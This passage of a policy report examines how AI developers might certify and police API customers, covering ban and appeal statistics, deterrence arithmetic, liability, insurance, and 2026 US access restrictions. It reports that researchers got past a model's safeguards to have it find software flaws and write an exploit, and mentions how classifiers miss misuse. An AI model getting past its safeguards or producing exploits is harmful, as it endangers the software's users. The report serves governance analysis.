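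OpenAI could have tested the claim cheaply by buying the toy, saying an unusual sentence to it, and searching that day's logs for the same words. A match would have shown OpenAI which account to close. If there was no match, the toy probably used another company's model, although the words would also be missing from the logs if the account had zero data retention.

The case also suggests why classifiers miss such problems. Directions for lighting a match are harmless when an adult with a gas stove asks for them, but dangerous when they come from a toy bear made for children, and the user's age may not appear anywhere in the text. A tester who buys the toy knows it is for children. One case can't show how often outsiders find problems first, and OpenAI doesn't publish figures that would. But outside testers clearly notice things that may be missing from a log, so a certification scheme should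 have a public address for reports and tell the people who send them what came of them. OpenAI says it will tell people the outcome of their reports "as appropriate".

### What the figures on banned accounts leave out

Anthropic publishes the numbers of accounts banned, appeals received and bans overturned. The last column below shows overturned bans divided by appeals.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
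|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, and overturned about 25 times as many bans (Anthropic, 2026). A larger share of appeals succeeded, which suggests that the company made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, though it may also have begun to judge appeals more generously.

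The number of wrongful bans is hard to estimate because only about 3% of banned users appealed. If everyone else deserved the ban, Anthropic made about 42,000 mistakes. If users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate as those who did, it made about 1.2 million. The true number is probably in between, since wrongly banned users have more reason to appeal but many of them won't.

The rise in bans doesn't show that misuse grew eightfold either, because one fraudster can open thousands of accounts. Anthropic has also broadened its description of what leads to a ban. In August 2025 it mentioned only its usage policy, while in January 2026 it added breaches of its consumer and commercial terms and of its policy on which countries it serves. If it began counting bans for those breaches at the same time, the later rows include types of bans that the earlier rows leave out.

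The main gap for certification is that the totals do not separate API customers from people using the chat app. They also don't show why Anthropic banned each account, how it found the violation or how long appeals took. A customer deciding whether to join the cyber programme can't tell from the totals how often Anthropic suspends certified security teams, or how often it does so by mistake.

OpenAI publishes less about bans. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 child-safety reports and 620 government requests for non-content data in the first half of 2026, but gives no total for banned accounts. OpenAI's reports under the EU's Digital Services Act cover only EU users, and the services it lists as covered include its developer forum and its Sora video generator.

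Both companies could publish a short table for each access tier, showing how many customers they warned, suspended and removed, what first alerted them to each problem, and how many decisions they reversed. If a tier has very few customers, they might need to combine figures so that nobody could identify those customers.

### How likely detection has to be

Most of this monitoring is designed to detect misuse. A firm that falsely attests to its security may send the same requests as an honest one, so the developer needs another way to discourage lying.

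If the example firm signs the attestation but doesn't install the controls, it is $40,000 a year better off, even after its higher losses from breaches. If it cares only about money, it will tell the truth when the yearly chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is more than $40,000.

Suppose the developer removes any firm it catches. The firm must then spend $100,000 to switch suppliers and loses a certification reward worth $40,000, so removal costs it $140,000. The threat of removal is enough only if the developer catches at least 29% of such firms each year ($40,000 / $140,000).

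| Yearly chance of detection | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 4% | $1,000,000 |
| 10% | $400,000 |
| 29% | about $140,000 |
| 50% | $80,000 |
| 100% | $40,000 |

The first row describes a developer that checks nothing until a customer has a serious breach. A firm without controls has one in 4% of years. The breach would cost the firm $1 million, and a $1 million penalty would take the rest of its $2 million in assets. At 10%, removal supplies only $140,000 of the $400,000 needed. The other $260,000 would have to come from somewhere else, such as a contractual payment or court-ordered damages.

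Random inspections are a cheaper way to raise the chance of detection. If an inspection always finds missing controls, the developer needs to inspect 29% of customers each year. At $15,000 an inspection, this averages about $4,300 per customer, compared with $15,000 if it inspected everyone. If inspections missed a fifth of the customers who lie about their controls, the developer would need to inspect 36%.

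The threat of removal is weaker for a customer that can leave easily. If the firm could switch suppliers for $20,000, perhaps by moving to an open-weight model, removal would cost it only $60,000, and the developer would have to catch two out of every three firms that lie.

Wrongly removing honest firms also weakens deterrence, because it makes honesty less rewarding. If the developer wrongly removes 5% of honest firms each year, an honest firm expects to lose $7,000 a year, and the chance of catching a liar has to rise from 29% to about 34% to keep honesty the better choice. A fair appeals process therefore helps deterrence, as long as it clears more honest firms than dishonest ones.

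Enforcing a control through the platform often works better than any of these threats. For example, a firm gains nothing by lying about its key settings, because the Claude Console checks them. Anthropic doesn't have to catch anyone lying or argue about intent, and an honest firm that chose the wrong setting can correct it.

The platform can't see every control, but enforcing some of them makes it less profitable to lie about the rest. If it enforced controls that accounted for half of the cost and half of the benefit, the example firm could gain only $20,000 a year by lying about the others. The threat of removal would then be enough to deter the firm if the developer caught 14% of liars, about half the share needed before. The developer could use its inspections to check things that only a visitor can, such as whether the company really controls its laptops.

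### Notice, repair and appeal

A customer needs to know what a problem is to fix it. OpenAI's account warnings can include instructions and a deadline, and customers can appeal through a link in the email or a separate form. However, under its general policy, OpenAI only "may notify" people of a sanction and its reasons.

Some customers say they got no useful explanation. *Account Deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, describes a subscriber of more than three years who had built over 15 AI agents for daily work. According to the post, OpenAI closed the account without a clear explanation on 9 July 2026 and then rejected an appeal without giving reasons. In another post, *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information*, a developer complains that OpenAI shuts off API customers for their end users' requests without any discussion. Nobody has verified either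 post's claims, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for its decisions. But a customer that doesn't know why it lost access can't correct the problem or show that OpenAI is mistaken.

A notice can usefully name the rule, the dates, the project and the key or end user involved without explaining how the system detected the problem. Disclosing that would help attackers, who could learn exactly which wording triggers a classifier.

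How much warning a customer should get depends on the danger. The time limits in this example are only suggestions.

| Problem | First action | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| A missing control, with no sign of misuse | Send a notice and leave access on | 14 days to fix it |
| A stolen key | Cancel that key immediately | A new key once it has closed the leak |
| Misuse by one end user | Suspend that user | Three days to investigate and reply |
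| A suspected false attestation | Pause special access but keep ordinary access | Ten days to produce evidence before any removal |
| An attack under way, or a threat to life | Suspend the whole account if a narrower step won't work | Reasons and a human review within a day |

Narrow suspensions matter because other people may depend on the customer. Closing the example firm's whole account over one stolen login would cut off its 20 hospitals, even though cancelling that login would stop the thief just as well.

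A firm that expects to lose its certificate over a stolen key will be tempted to replace the key quietly instead of reporting the theft, which would keep the developer from learning what the thief did with it. Customers who report a theft promptly should therefore keep their certificate while they fix the cause, unless an investigation shows that they lied about their controls.

Someone who did not make the original decision should hear an appeal. That person needs evidence, and under Private Safety Processing the customer may hold the only copy. A law firm might be innocent but unable to show OpenAI the documents that prove it. The firm and OpenAI could agree on an outside reviewer with a duty of confidentiality, who would read the disputed requests and report only whether they broke the rules.

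A removed customer also needs to know whether it can return. Anthropic's seven-day wait applies to rejected applicants, and its guide sets no waiting period for removed customers. A firm that lied about its controls could reasonably be kept out for a year and then inspected before it regains access. A firm that only missed a deadline could return as soon as it has made the repair, because keeping it out longer would not make anyone safer.

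## Liability, insurance and legal duties

Removing a careless customer protects future victims but does not compensate the people the customer has already harmed. Whether anyone compensates them depends on contracts and the law. Customers that expect to pay for a breach also have a reason to prevent one.

### Indemnities and caps in the contract

A developer and its customer can agree which of them will bear a loss, but a third party can still sue either of them. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that such contracts can include an indemnity in either party's favour. In 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms contained both. The developer would defend a customer accused of infringing intellectual property by using the service, and the customer would defend the developer against claims arising from the customer's own data or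 misuse of the service. For most other losses, neither side owed the other more than the customer had paid in the previous 12 months.

If the service failed and cost the example firm $1 million, a cap like this would let the firm recover only $300,000, its yearly API bill. The cap usually doesn't apply to the customer's indemnity, so if a victim sued the developer because the firm had broken the usage rules, the firm could owe the developer millions.

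These clauses protect the developer from its customers' mistakes, but they don't reward careful customers, because the same terms apply whatever controls a customer has. Microsoft's copyright indemnity is an exception because it depends on safeguards. A developer could reward certified customers by raising the cap on its own liability to them.

### Negligence and the problem of proof

A victim who has no contract with the customer usually has to rely on tort law, which requires everyone to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. American courts sometimes judge what is reasonable with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a defendant was careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The example firm's controls cost $60,000 a year and save other people $80,000, so by this formula the firm is careless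 to go without them. If the controls worked only half as well, they would save other people $40,000, and the firm would not be careless to go without them. A court applying the formula therefore needs the same evidence of how well the controls work as the designers of a certification scheme do.

Proving the claim is much harder. A victim who managed to trace a stolen API key to its owner would still have to show that the owner was careless, and answer the objection that a thief caused the harm. Many American courts also reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, which cyberattacks often cause. Williams and colleagues add that victims know far less than developers about how the models work, and that courts develop new rules slowly. They mention one possible remedy, a legal presumption that the developer was responsible unless it proves otherwise.

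They also suggest that official guidance, even if voluntary, could influence what a court regards as reasonable care. A published certification standard might have the same effect. A victim's lawyer could then compare a firm's controls with the standard, even if the firm had never applied for a certificate.

### Product liability in the European Union

Under product liability, a victim must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A child burned after following an AI toy's instructions might therefore have a claim against the toy maker and, if the model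 was defective, against the model's supplier. Neither company can use a contract to exclude its liability to the child.

The directive also helps victims of poor security. Courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product was defective, and a maker stays fully liable to the victim even if a hacker's actions contributed to the harm. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses.

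Only individuals can claim, however, and only for certain kinds of harm, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of personal files. A hospital could not use the directive to recover its own losses from the example firm. If a thief only copied a patient's medical records, the patient would probably need to rely on privacy law. The victim of an attack that used a stolen API key would usually have no defective product on which to base a claim.

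### Why the example firm still declines the controls

Suppose the example firm faced strict liability, meaning it had to pay for harm to other people whether or not it had been careless, and that victims could always identify it. If it had to bear half of the $4 million in harm to others, a breach would cost it $3 million in total. Cutting the yearly chance of a breach from 4% to 2% would then save it $60,000 a year on average, which equals the price of the controls, so they would be worth buying if the firm bore any share above half.

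But the firm has only $2 million, which must also cover its own $1 million loss, so it can't lose more than $2 million in total, whatever a court awards. The controls are therefore worth at most $40,000 a year to it (2% of $2 million), so it still declines them, and would do so even if the damages were doubled.

A negligence rule works better in this case, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes its victims nothing. The controls would cut the firm's expected annual loss from $80,000 (4% of $2 million) to $20,000, which covers only its own share of the harm. The $60,000 saving equals the cost of the controls, so the firm has no financial reason to adopt or reject them.

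This result depends on victims finding the firm. If they could trace only one breach in ten, the firm's expected loss without controls would fall to $44,000. The controls would then save the firm $24,000, which is $36,000 less than they cost. That shortfall is almost as large as it would be with no liability. This is probably the more realistic case, because the owner of a stolen key is so hard to identify.

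### Compulsory insurance

An insurer can pay victims more than the firm owns. Suppose a law imposed strict liability and made the firm carry $4 million of insurance for harm to others. If the premium equalled the expected claims, with nothing added for the insurer's costs and profit, it would be $160,000 a year without controls and $80,000 with them. The table shows the firm's expected costs under each rule, including the controls if it installs them.

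| Rule | Yearly cost without controls | Yearly cost with controls | Cheaper choice for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $40,000 | $80,000 | Decline them |
| Strict liability | $80,000 | $100,000 | Decline them |
| Negligence | $80,000 | $80,000 | No difference |
| Strict liability with $4 million of insurance | $200,000 | $160,000 | Install them |

Insurance changes the firm's decision only if the premium depends on the controls. If the insurer charged every firm $120,000, the controls would again save the firm only $20,000, and it would decline them. The insurer has to offer a discount of at least $40,000 for the firm to adopt them.

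A smaller policy would also be enough to change the firm's decision. With $1 million of cover on top of the firm's $2 million in assets, $3 million would be at stake, the point where the controls begin to pay. Victims would recover less, though. After a $4 million breach, they would get $1 million from the insurer and at most the $1 million the firm had left.

A single developer would find it hard to demand full cover. The requirement would raise the firm's yearly cost from $80,000 to $160,000, so if the firm switched to a rival supplier that didn't demand insurance, it would recover the $100,000 cost of switching within 15 months. A law that applied whichever model a firm used would avoid this problem.

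The Institute for Law & AI argues for mandatory liability insurance for AI developers because insurers would be risking their own money on their assessments. Insurers have an advantage over an auditor paid by the company it certifies, because an insurer that overlooks bad security has to pay the resulting claims. The same reasoning applies to the developers' customers, if insurers can tell good security from bad.

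### How well insurers judge security

In a 2019 paper, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined the pricing formulas that American cyber insurers had filed with regulators. Some insurers adjusted the price for particular security controls, but many charged a flat rate or set prices using factors such as the customer's revenue and industry. Insurers became stricter after heavy ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021, and many began to require multi-factor authentication.

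Insurers still learned about an applicant's security largely from the applicant's own answers. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the company agreed to the cancellation. The threat of losing cover gives firms a reason to answer truthfully. But if a policy is meant to compensate third parties, cancelling it could leave them unpaid because the firm lied. A compulsory scheme should make the insurer pay the victims first and then recover the money from the firm, as many countries do with car insurance.

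AI risks are harder to price because insurers have few past claims to go on, and some insurers are trying to avoid covering these risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI liabilities. If the example firm's general policy had such an exclusion, it might not cover harm caused by the firm's chatbot.

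Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025 for losses caused by AI products that don't work as promised, and the AI Underwriting Company arranges cover alongside its AIUC-1 standard. So AI risks can be insured, but nobody yet knows whether these insurers are charging the right prices.

Many customers also depend on the same few models and tools. An insurer that covered 1,000 firms like the example firm, all with good controls, would collect $80 million a year in premiums. If a flaw in one popular product let attackers into 100 of them at once, the claims would come to $400 million, or five years of premiums. The insurer would have to hold a large reserve against such an event, and its customers would pay for that reserve. If a legislature made insurance compulsory before enough insurers were willing to sell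 it at a reasonable price, it would in effect ban small firms from using the models.

### Certificates that help in court

A certificate could make negligence law work better by making a careful firm more confident that a court will recognise its care. Suppose victims always identify the firm, but courts wrongly find it negligent half the time when it has the controls. Its expected loss with controls would then rise from $20,000 to $30,000 a year, and installing them would leave it $10,000 worse off. A certificate that courts reliably accepted would remove this disadvantage.

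A certificate that blocked lawsuits altogether would be dangerous. If the firm could get one without installing the controls, it would again lose only its own $1 million in a breach, and the original $40,000 gap would return. According to the Institute for Law & AI, an early version of a California bill, SB 813, would have given developers such protection from tort claims if they were certified as meeting the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general.

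The law that California's governor signed on 9 September 2026 is much weaker. Its full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. Nobody has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit took place under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". This applies to anyone sued for developing, modifying or using an AI system, so API customers could benefit as well as developers.

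The wording refers only to whether an audit "has been performed", not to its result. A sensible court would want to know what the auditor found, and a bad report could help the victim. A firm that expects to fail may therefore avoid an audit, while one that expects to pass has a reason to pay for it.

California's governor signed AB 1405 on the same day. CIO Dive reports that the law creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The registry should help API customers find a suitable auditor, but it doesn't certify the customers themselves.

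Connecticut will run a more limited pilot programme from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031 under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). Each organisation applying to be a verifier must name the harms it will check for, define an acceptable level of each risk and propose ways to measure it. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for this approach, says that the state may approve up to five verifiers and that participation is voluntary for AI companies. Companies that pass will get "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. A University of Connecticut institute will evaluate the pilot.

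Requiring measurable targets is a good idea because it lets outsiders check whether certified products do less harm. But the Connecticut verifiers will assess AI models, and the example firm uses a model that someone else built. A certificate for that model would not show whether the firm's engineers had left an API key in a public web page. To help in a lawsuit over stolen access, a certificate would have to cover the customer's own security.

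A legislature could go further than either state without granting full immunity. It could presume that a certified customer took reasonable care, but let the victim rebut the presumption by showing that the certificate had expired, the customer had lied to the auditor, or the breach involved something the auditor never examined.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of customers

Liability applies only after someone has been harmed, whereas the EU's AI Act sets duties in advance. Its main duties for businesses that use AI concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used to choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Businesses that use these systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules until 2 December 2027 for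 most of these uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need EU safety approval.

A customer also takes on the heavier duties of a provider if it makes a substantial change to a high-risk system, sells one under its own name, or adapts a general-purpose system for a high-risk use. A company that turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would become a provider, even though it had not trained the model.

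Almost no API customer will modify a model enough to take on the legal duties of a model provider. The European Commission's guidelines from July 2025 generally treat a customer as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Williams and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, typically takes less than 1% of the computing power used in the original training.

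The example firm's service for hospitals would probably fall outside the high-risk rules too, because under the Act's recitals, components used only for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. The AI Act therefore covers many uses that could lead to unfair treatment, but it leaves most of the security problems in this chain to other laws. One is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027.

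### Whether to regulate developers or their customers

Williams and colleagues consider whether governments should close this gap by regulating "downstream developers", meaning anyone who modifies another company's model. The term covers those who fine-tune a model or build software around it to make it more capable, but not customers who use it unchanged. They worry that a modification can undo the original developer's safeguards, sometimes by accident, and cite one study in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

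One option is to regulate these customers directly. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the developer, and honest customers would know their legal duties. But there are many of them. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which allows modifications, grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Inspecting every customer would be expensive, the paperwork would be hardest on start-ups, and a customer that reaches a model only through an API may be unable to tell whether its changes have damaged the model's safeguards.

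Governments could instead make the original developers responsible for reducing these risks, for example by checking who their customers are, monitoring use and limiting what customers can change. There are few of these developers, and many already do some of this. But a developer facing penalties might ban useful modifications or store far more of its customers' data than it needs. The regulator would also have no direct power over a customer that got round the developer's restrictions.

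The lightest option is to issue voluntary guidance and clarify how tort law applies. This costs little, but small firms may ignore the guidance, and victims would still struggle to prove their claims.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance, putting duties on developers when governments regulate them, and monitoring customers to see whether they need direct rules. Such rules would cover only customers that modified a regulated model and either knowingly weakened its safeguards or had reason to think they had made it unacceptably dangerous. Those customers would have to register and show that the risk was under control. Starting with developers is reasonable because, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, there are surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models. Developer-run certification fits this approach because a government could require it and inspect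 a handful of developers instead of thousands of customers.

### How a weak rule can make products less safe

There is also a strategic reason not to regulate customers alone. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) built a mathematical model in which a developer makes a product safe to some level and a customer then makes it safer. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the product's safety. Each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds, so each unit costs more than the last.

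Suppose each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the developer and customer split equally. With no rule, each adds 0.25, because beyond that point more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's total safety is then 0.5. Now suppose a regulator bars the customer from selling anything below 0.49. Although the product already exceeds that minimum, the rule lets the developer add nothing and leave all the work to the customer. The customer spends 0.2401 to reach 0.49 and receives 0.245 in revenue, so it stays in business with almost no profit.

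Without the rule, the developer would lose by doing this, because the customer would add only 0.25. The developer's half of the revenue would be 0.125, less than the 0.1875 profit it makes by contributing.

| | No rule | Minimum of 0.49 for the customer only | Minimums of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety added by the customer | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
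| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Customer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.0049 | 0.25 |

The last column shows that rules on both companies can make the product safer and both companies richer. Each is willing to invest more if it can be sure the other will too, and the rules provide that assurance. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version of the model, there is always some weak minimum on the customer alone that backfires if both companies receive part of the revenue. However, a minimum at or above the level they would have reached without a rule can't backfire.

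In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers, who might then become less careful. He also says the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. The fall in safety in this example is small, and the model leaves out the harm to outsiders that would justify regulation.

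The argument applies only to work that either company could do. A developer can't look after its customers' laptops, so making customers secure them doesn't give the developer less to do. But both companies can test products and block harmful answers. OpenAI's statement that toy makers were responsible for keeping children safe shows how a developer might leave such work to its customers. A certification scheme should therefore also list what the developer must keep doing however many of its customers hold certificates, such as running its classifiers and investigating reports from outsiders.

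### What made rewards and penalties work in other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares seven American regimes that get companies to meet security standards in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and defence. It is about how frontier developers protect their own models, but many of the difficulties would be the same for API customers.

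Relying on companies' own statements worked badly. The health department at first depended mainly on hospitals and other health businesses to assess themselves, and found widespread failures when it began auditing a sample. The Defense Department let its contractors attest to their own security until audits in 2019 found that some lacked multi-factor authentication. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win work.

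Penalties worked only if someone had the power and the staff to impose them. The electricity industry's standards were voluntary, and some companies didn't follow them fully. In 2005 Congress gave the industry body that ran the standards the power to penalise companies. In health care, the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while breaches and complaints rose. A developer that promises to inspect its customers could face a similar staff shortage if it gains customers faster than it hires inspectors.

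Some regimes withdraw a benefit instead of imposing a fine. A cloud company that stops meeting the US government's security standard can lose its authorisation to serve federal agencies. Mitch and colleagues note that this works only if companies value the benefit more than the cost of complying, and that some firms give up classified work rather than comply. Delays in approval can also weaken the incentive. When approvals for cloud services fell behind, some agencies used unapproved services. A security team waiting months for access to a restricted model might turn to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

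Bad publicity is a cheaper penalty. The US health department publishes a list of breaches that affect more than 500 people, known as the "wall of shame". Mitch and colleagues think publicity works best in industries that depend on trust, where clients can leave or sue. Publicity would therefore put more pressure on a firm that sells to hospitals than on one that uses a model only for its own work. Listing every breach could discourage customers from reporting stolen API keys, so a developer would do better to name only firms that hid a breach or refused to fix its cause.

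Most of the regimes rarely used their harshest penalties, and first gave a company a plan and a deadline for fixing the problem. Mitch and colleagues could not tell which regime produced the best security because there was too little public data on how secure the companies were. Their findings are therefore better evidence about what makes companies follow rules than about which rules prevent breaches.

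They also found that small companies had the most trouble. Many firms with fewer than 50 staff said security rules made it hard to enter defence contracting because they had no security team to handle the initial work or yearly updates. Where the government could not relax a requirement, it offered free advice and training. The 40-person example firm would probably need similar help.

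## Keeping access open

Strict certification also turns away people who would have used the models well, and nobody counts what they would have done. The theft of an API key shows up as charges on the customer's bill, but a flaw that a rejected researcher would have found goes unrecorded until somebody exploits it.

### Who bears the cost

Certification is disproportionately expensive for small firms because much of its cost does not fall with the customer's size. A $15,000 audit costs the example firm $375 for each of its 40 employees, but would cost a company with 4,000 employees only $3.75 each. The larger company probably also has staff whose job is to fill in security questionnaires, while the smaller one has to take an engineer off product work.

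Open-source maintainers, who look after software that anyone may use, often work unpaid. A maintainer may have no registered company, company email domain or client references, even if thousands of businesses run the code. A scheme that shuts out such a maintainer also harms those businesses. Independent researchers have the same trouble with paperwork. Some also look for faults in the AI developers' own models, so they need permission from the companies they criticise.

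Foreign customers can meet every security requirement and still lose access because of a US government decision, as happened in June 2026. A customer that competes with the developer must describe its product and clients to a rival that can then refuse it access.

### OpenAI's case for breadth and Anthropic's for caution

In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic defended nearly opposite policies on access for defenders. Gold reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that OpenAI was opening Trusted Access for Cyber to vetted federal, state and local agencies. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, said OpenAI did not think it alone should decide who gets its tools. She wanted to help everyone who needs cyber defence, not only "the Fortune 50 or the biggest fanciest companies". Her argument is strong because criminals also attack town halls and school districts,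 which have few defenders of their own.

Anthropic was releasing Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing because, it argued, controlling access was the best way to improve security worldwide. It said a more gradual approach was needed to slow the arms race that AI had set off among hackers. A cautious release leaves thieves fewer accounts to steal and gives the first partners time to repair important software.

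A rough calculation supports careful reviews, even if they delay honest customers. Suppose reviews delay 500 honest security teams by six weeks, and access saves each team $60,000 of staff time a year, as it did for the testing firm in the earlier example. The delay costs the teams about $3.5 million in total. A serious breach at the example firm costs $5 million in total across everyone affected, so preventing one would justify the delay.

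But this leaves out the people whose software the teams would have fixed. If each team's work in those six weeks would have spared others $10,000 of harm, the delay costs $8.5 million and has to prevent two breaches to be worthwhile. Glasswing's partners found so many flaws that $10,000 may be far too low for teams like theirs, but it may be too high for later applicants, since Anthropic chose the first partners for the importance of their software.

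The two policies have since moved closer together. Anthropic now takes applications from any organisation, while OpenAI has closed its Red tier to most individuals. But in June the US government began to make some of these access decisions itself.

### The June restrictions

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. A week later Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

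On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign-national employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its other models stayed available.

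The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which runs Anthropic's models on its cloud. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model tested could produce the exploit, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5.

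Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Alex Stamos reached it too. Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook who now works for the AI security company Corridor, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models already pose. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organised asking the government to lift the directive, according to *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026). Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that attackers ignore policy that binds defenders.

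Stamos gave his fullest criticism in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*. He said that when the aviation regulator grounds a Boeing plane, Boeing knows why and what it must do to get the plane flying again, but Anthropic knew neither. He also thought Anthropic had partly brought this on itself by playing up Mythos, and he accepted that a model that can write complete, working exploits is a real concern. He wanted written rules aimed at that ability and enforced fairly.

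The government gave its reasons only in outline. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the letter referred to technologies "essential to the national security of the United States". Officials feared that hackers could use such models to attack critical computer networks. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and in effect announced a "cyber weapon".

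The government had reason to investigate, because Amazon had got past a safeguard that Anthropic had described as very strong. A government that waits for proof of harm may also act too late. However, the government has not published evidence that Fable gave attackers anything new, so outsiders can't tell whether the directive prevented any harm.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers the administration had approved, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. OpenAI did not name the customers. It defended releasing the model in stages, arguing that the model's risks were uncertain, but said government selection of customers should not become "the long-term default".

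The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that 18 days had passed since the withdrawal. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so settling the dispute has inconvenienced programmers who had no part in it.

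Anthropic knew its few Mythos 5 partners, so it could have limited the damage by recording each approved user's nationality and cutting off only the people the directive named. Keeping such records would be impractical for Fable 5, which was meant for hundreds of millions of users. It would also burden employers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The example firm would have to ask all 40 of its staff for their nationality, and might then be tempted to stop hiring foreigners, which US employment law generally forbids.

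### Confusion over trusted partners

After the export controls ended, it was still unclear who chooses the customers. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. Both statements could be true, since a government can choose a model's first customers without formally approving its release.

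Companies wanted to join the government's "trusted partner" programme because its members get models before the public does. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that membership was in high demand across corporate America and that confusion about the programme was widespread. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the government had not published its framework for reviewing models. Large companies had seen it, most open-source developers had not, and a coalition from the left and right wanted it made public. The framework covers models, not their customers, but secrecy would also put small firms at a disadvantage in a certification scheme, because they could not prepare for requirements that only their larger competitors had seen.

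The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the AI Security Institute in Britain, a close US ally, until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An official said the aim was to secure American systems first. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, though the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it. RUSI warns that such episodes will push other countries towards building their own models or relying on open-weight ones.

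### How substitutes limit enforcement

Removal is a weak penalty for a customer that can easily go elsewhere. Open-weight models matter most here because no company can withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded.

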